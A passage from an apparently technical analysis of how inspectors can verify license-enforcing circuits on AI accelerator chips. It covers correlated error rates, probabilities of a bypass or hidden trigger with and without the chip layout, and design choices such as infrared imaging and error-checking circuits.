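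A subtler mistake is to multiply error rates when the errors aren't independent. Suppose the microscope has a 5% chance of missing a hidden trigger on one chip. Multiplying across ten chips gives a 0.05^10 chance of missing it on all of them, or about one in 10 trillion. That would be right if the misses had independent causes, such as dust landing at random on each chip. But if the 5% is the chance that the attacker built the trigger from cells that look like the specified ones, the microscope will miss it on all ten chips or on none. The chance of missing it is still 5%, which is why the table gives 5% for the whole imaging step.

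Doctors face the same problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes a bowel cancer test that detects 90% of cases. Two tests together would detect 99% if their errors were independent, but the review describes correlated results as more plausible. A tumor that the first test misses may also be harder than average for the second to detect.

The chance that a batch passes both tests is the chance that it passes the first multiplied by the chance that it passes the second, given that it passed the first. In the example, a batch missing the circuit passes the power test 10% of the time and imaging 1% of the time, so it passes both 0.1% of the time if the errors are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption if separate teams use separate equipment. If one dishonest laboratory ran both tests, the combined chance could be as high as 1%.

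### The same inspection without the layout

Now suppose the designer refuses to disclose any layout and provides only the rules for issuing licenses and communicating with the chip. The license challenges depend on the chip's answers, speed and random numbers, so they still provide good evidence against a decoy and a weakened random source.

The on-off comparison becomes much less informative because the verifier can measure a difference in power but can't predict how much the specified circuit should draw. This makes it harder to rule out firmware that imitates the circuit. Suppose the chance that such firmware passes the comparison rises from 10% to 80%.

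The verifier can still use fingerprints to find chips that differ from the rest. But the ten opened chips no longer provide a golden reference, because the verifier can compare their images only with each other, which shows at most that the ten are alike.

The verifier would also have to find the tiny license circuit and work out its function and connections from the images. If this is impractical, the imaging step drops out of the calculation:

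| Condition of the batch | Final probability with the layout | Final probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 82.5% | 63.9% |
| Omitted | 0.02% | 10.2% |
| Decoy | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Bypassed | 16.5% | 12.8% |
| Weakened | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Hidden trigger | 0.8% | 12.8% |

Without the layout, the verifier can still conclude that something checks licenses and controls the speed of the tested calculations, but not that a dedicated circuit does this or that the circuit has no hidden trigger. A sound batch is still only five times as likely as a bypassed one. The figure for a bypass is lower because more of the other failures remain possible, not because withholding the layout makes a bypass less likely.

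### Designing a chip for inspection

The bypass is the largest remaining doubt, so the most useful design choice would be to reduce the number of routes to the arithmetic units. An interlock outside the accelerator die, for example, would leave fewer places to search. If this allowed the verifier to detect nine out of ten bypasses in the inspection with the layout, the final probability that the batch is sound would rise from 82% to 97%.

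If the license circuit stays on the accelerator die, the designer could place it next to the logic it controls. Petrie recommends this because an attacker would then risk damaging the chip by trying to edit the circuit. This placement would also leave less of the enable line to image. Petrie would build the public key into the masks instead of programming it into each chip later, so imaging a few chips could confirm the key for the whole batch.

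Petrie also notes that random number generators are hard to verify, and suggests including some security blocks that don't need them. Each of these blocks would combine its identity number with a count of the licenses it has used, and permanently change one bit of memory for each license. About 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years. The verifier could skip collecting random numbers from these blocks, but would have to check that the owner could not disable the voltage source that changes the bits.

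A separate power connection for the license circuit would speed up the on-off comparison. If it reduced the noise from 1 watt to 0.1 watt, the test would take 40 seconds per chip instead of 67 minutes, and the whole batch would take just over two hours. The connection would need protection, because an attacker could use it to disturb the circuit's voltage.

The designer could also move the license circuit to a separate chip that inspectors can image without destroying it. Huang (2023) developed an inspection method that uses infrared light, which passes through silicon, to photograph a chip's circuitry from the back. According to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, an automated machine can image a whole chip in minutes. The resolution is about a micrometer, which is too coarse to show individual transistors on modern chips but fine enough to estimate how much logic a region contains.

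Infrared images complement tests that use scan access. A trojan can pass a scan test if it includes an unaltered copy of the circuit it changed, which gives the right answers during the test, but the copy takes up space. Huang estimates that infrared imaging can limit hidden logic on a 22-nanometer chip to the space of a couple dozen one-bit memory cells. That limit is tight enough to reveal a second signature-checking circuit, but a 400-transistor trigger takes up about that much space and might go undetected.

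To allow this inspection, the designer would have the back of the chip polished to a mirror finish and share the scan test patterns with the verifier. The verifier could permanently disable scan access after the test. Huang considers 22- and 28-nanometer processes suitable for chips that store secret keys, and they would probably be fast enough for a license circuit. The verifier could then image all 10,000 license chips and still deliver them to customers.

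If these tests missed a hidden trigger, it could still fire after delivery. Wu and colleagues propose circuits that continually check the chip's results for errors, during testing and in use. For a specialized circuit that performs a common signal-processing calculation, the checks added 7.4% to the area, but for general-purpose processors they added 114% to 165%. A license bypass gives correct results at an unauthorized speed, so to catch one, the checking circuit would have to compare the speed of the arithmetic units with the state of the license. The method also relies on the chip's source code being trustworthy, so a verifier who distrusts the designer would have to inspect the checking circuit as well.
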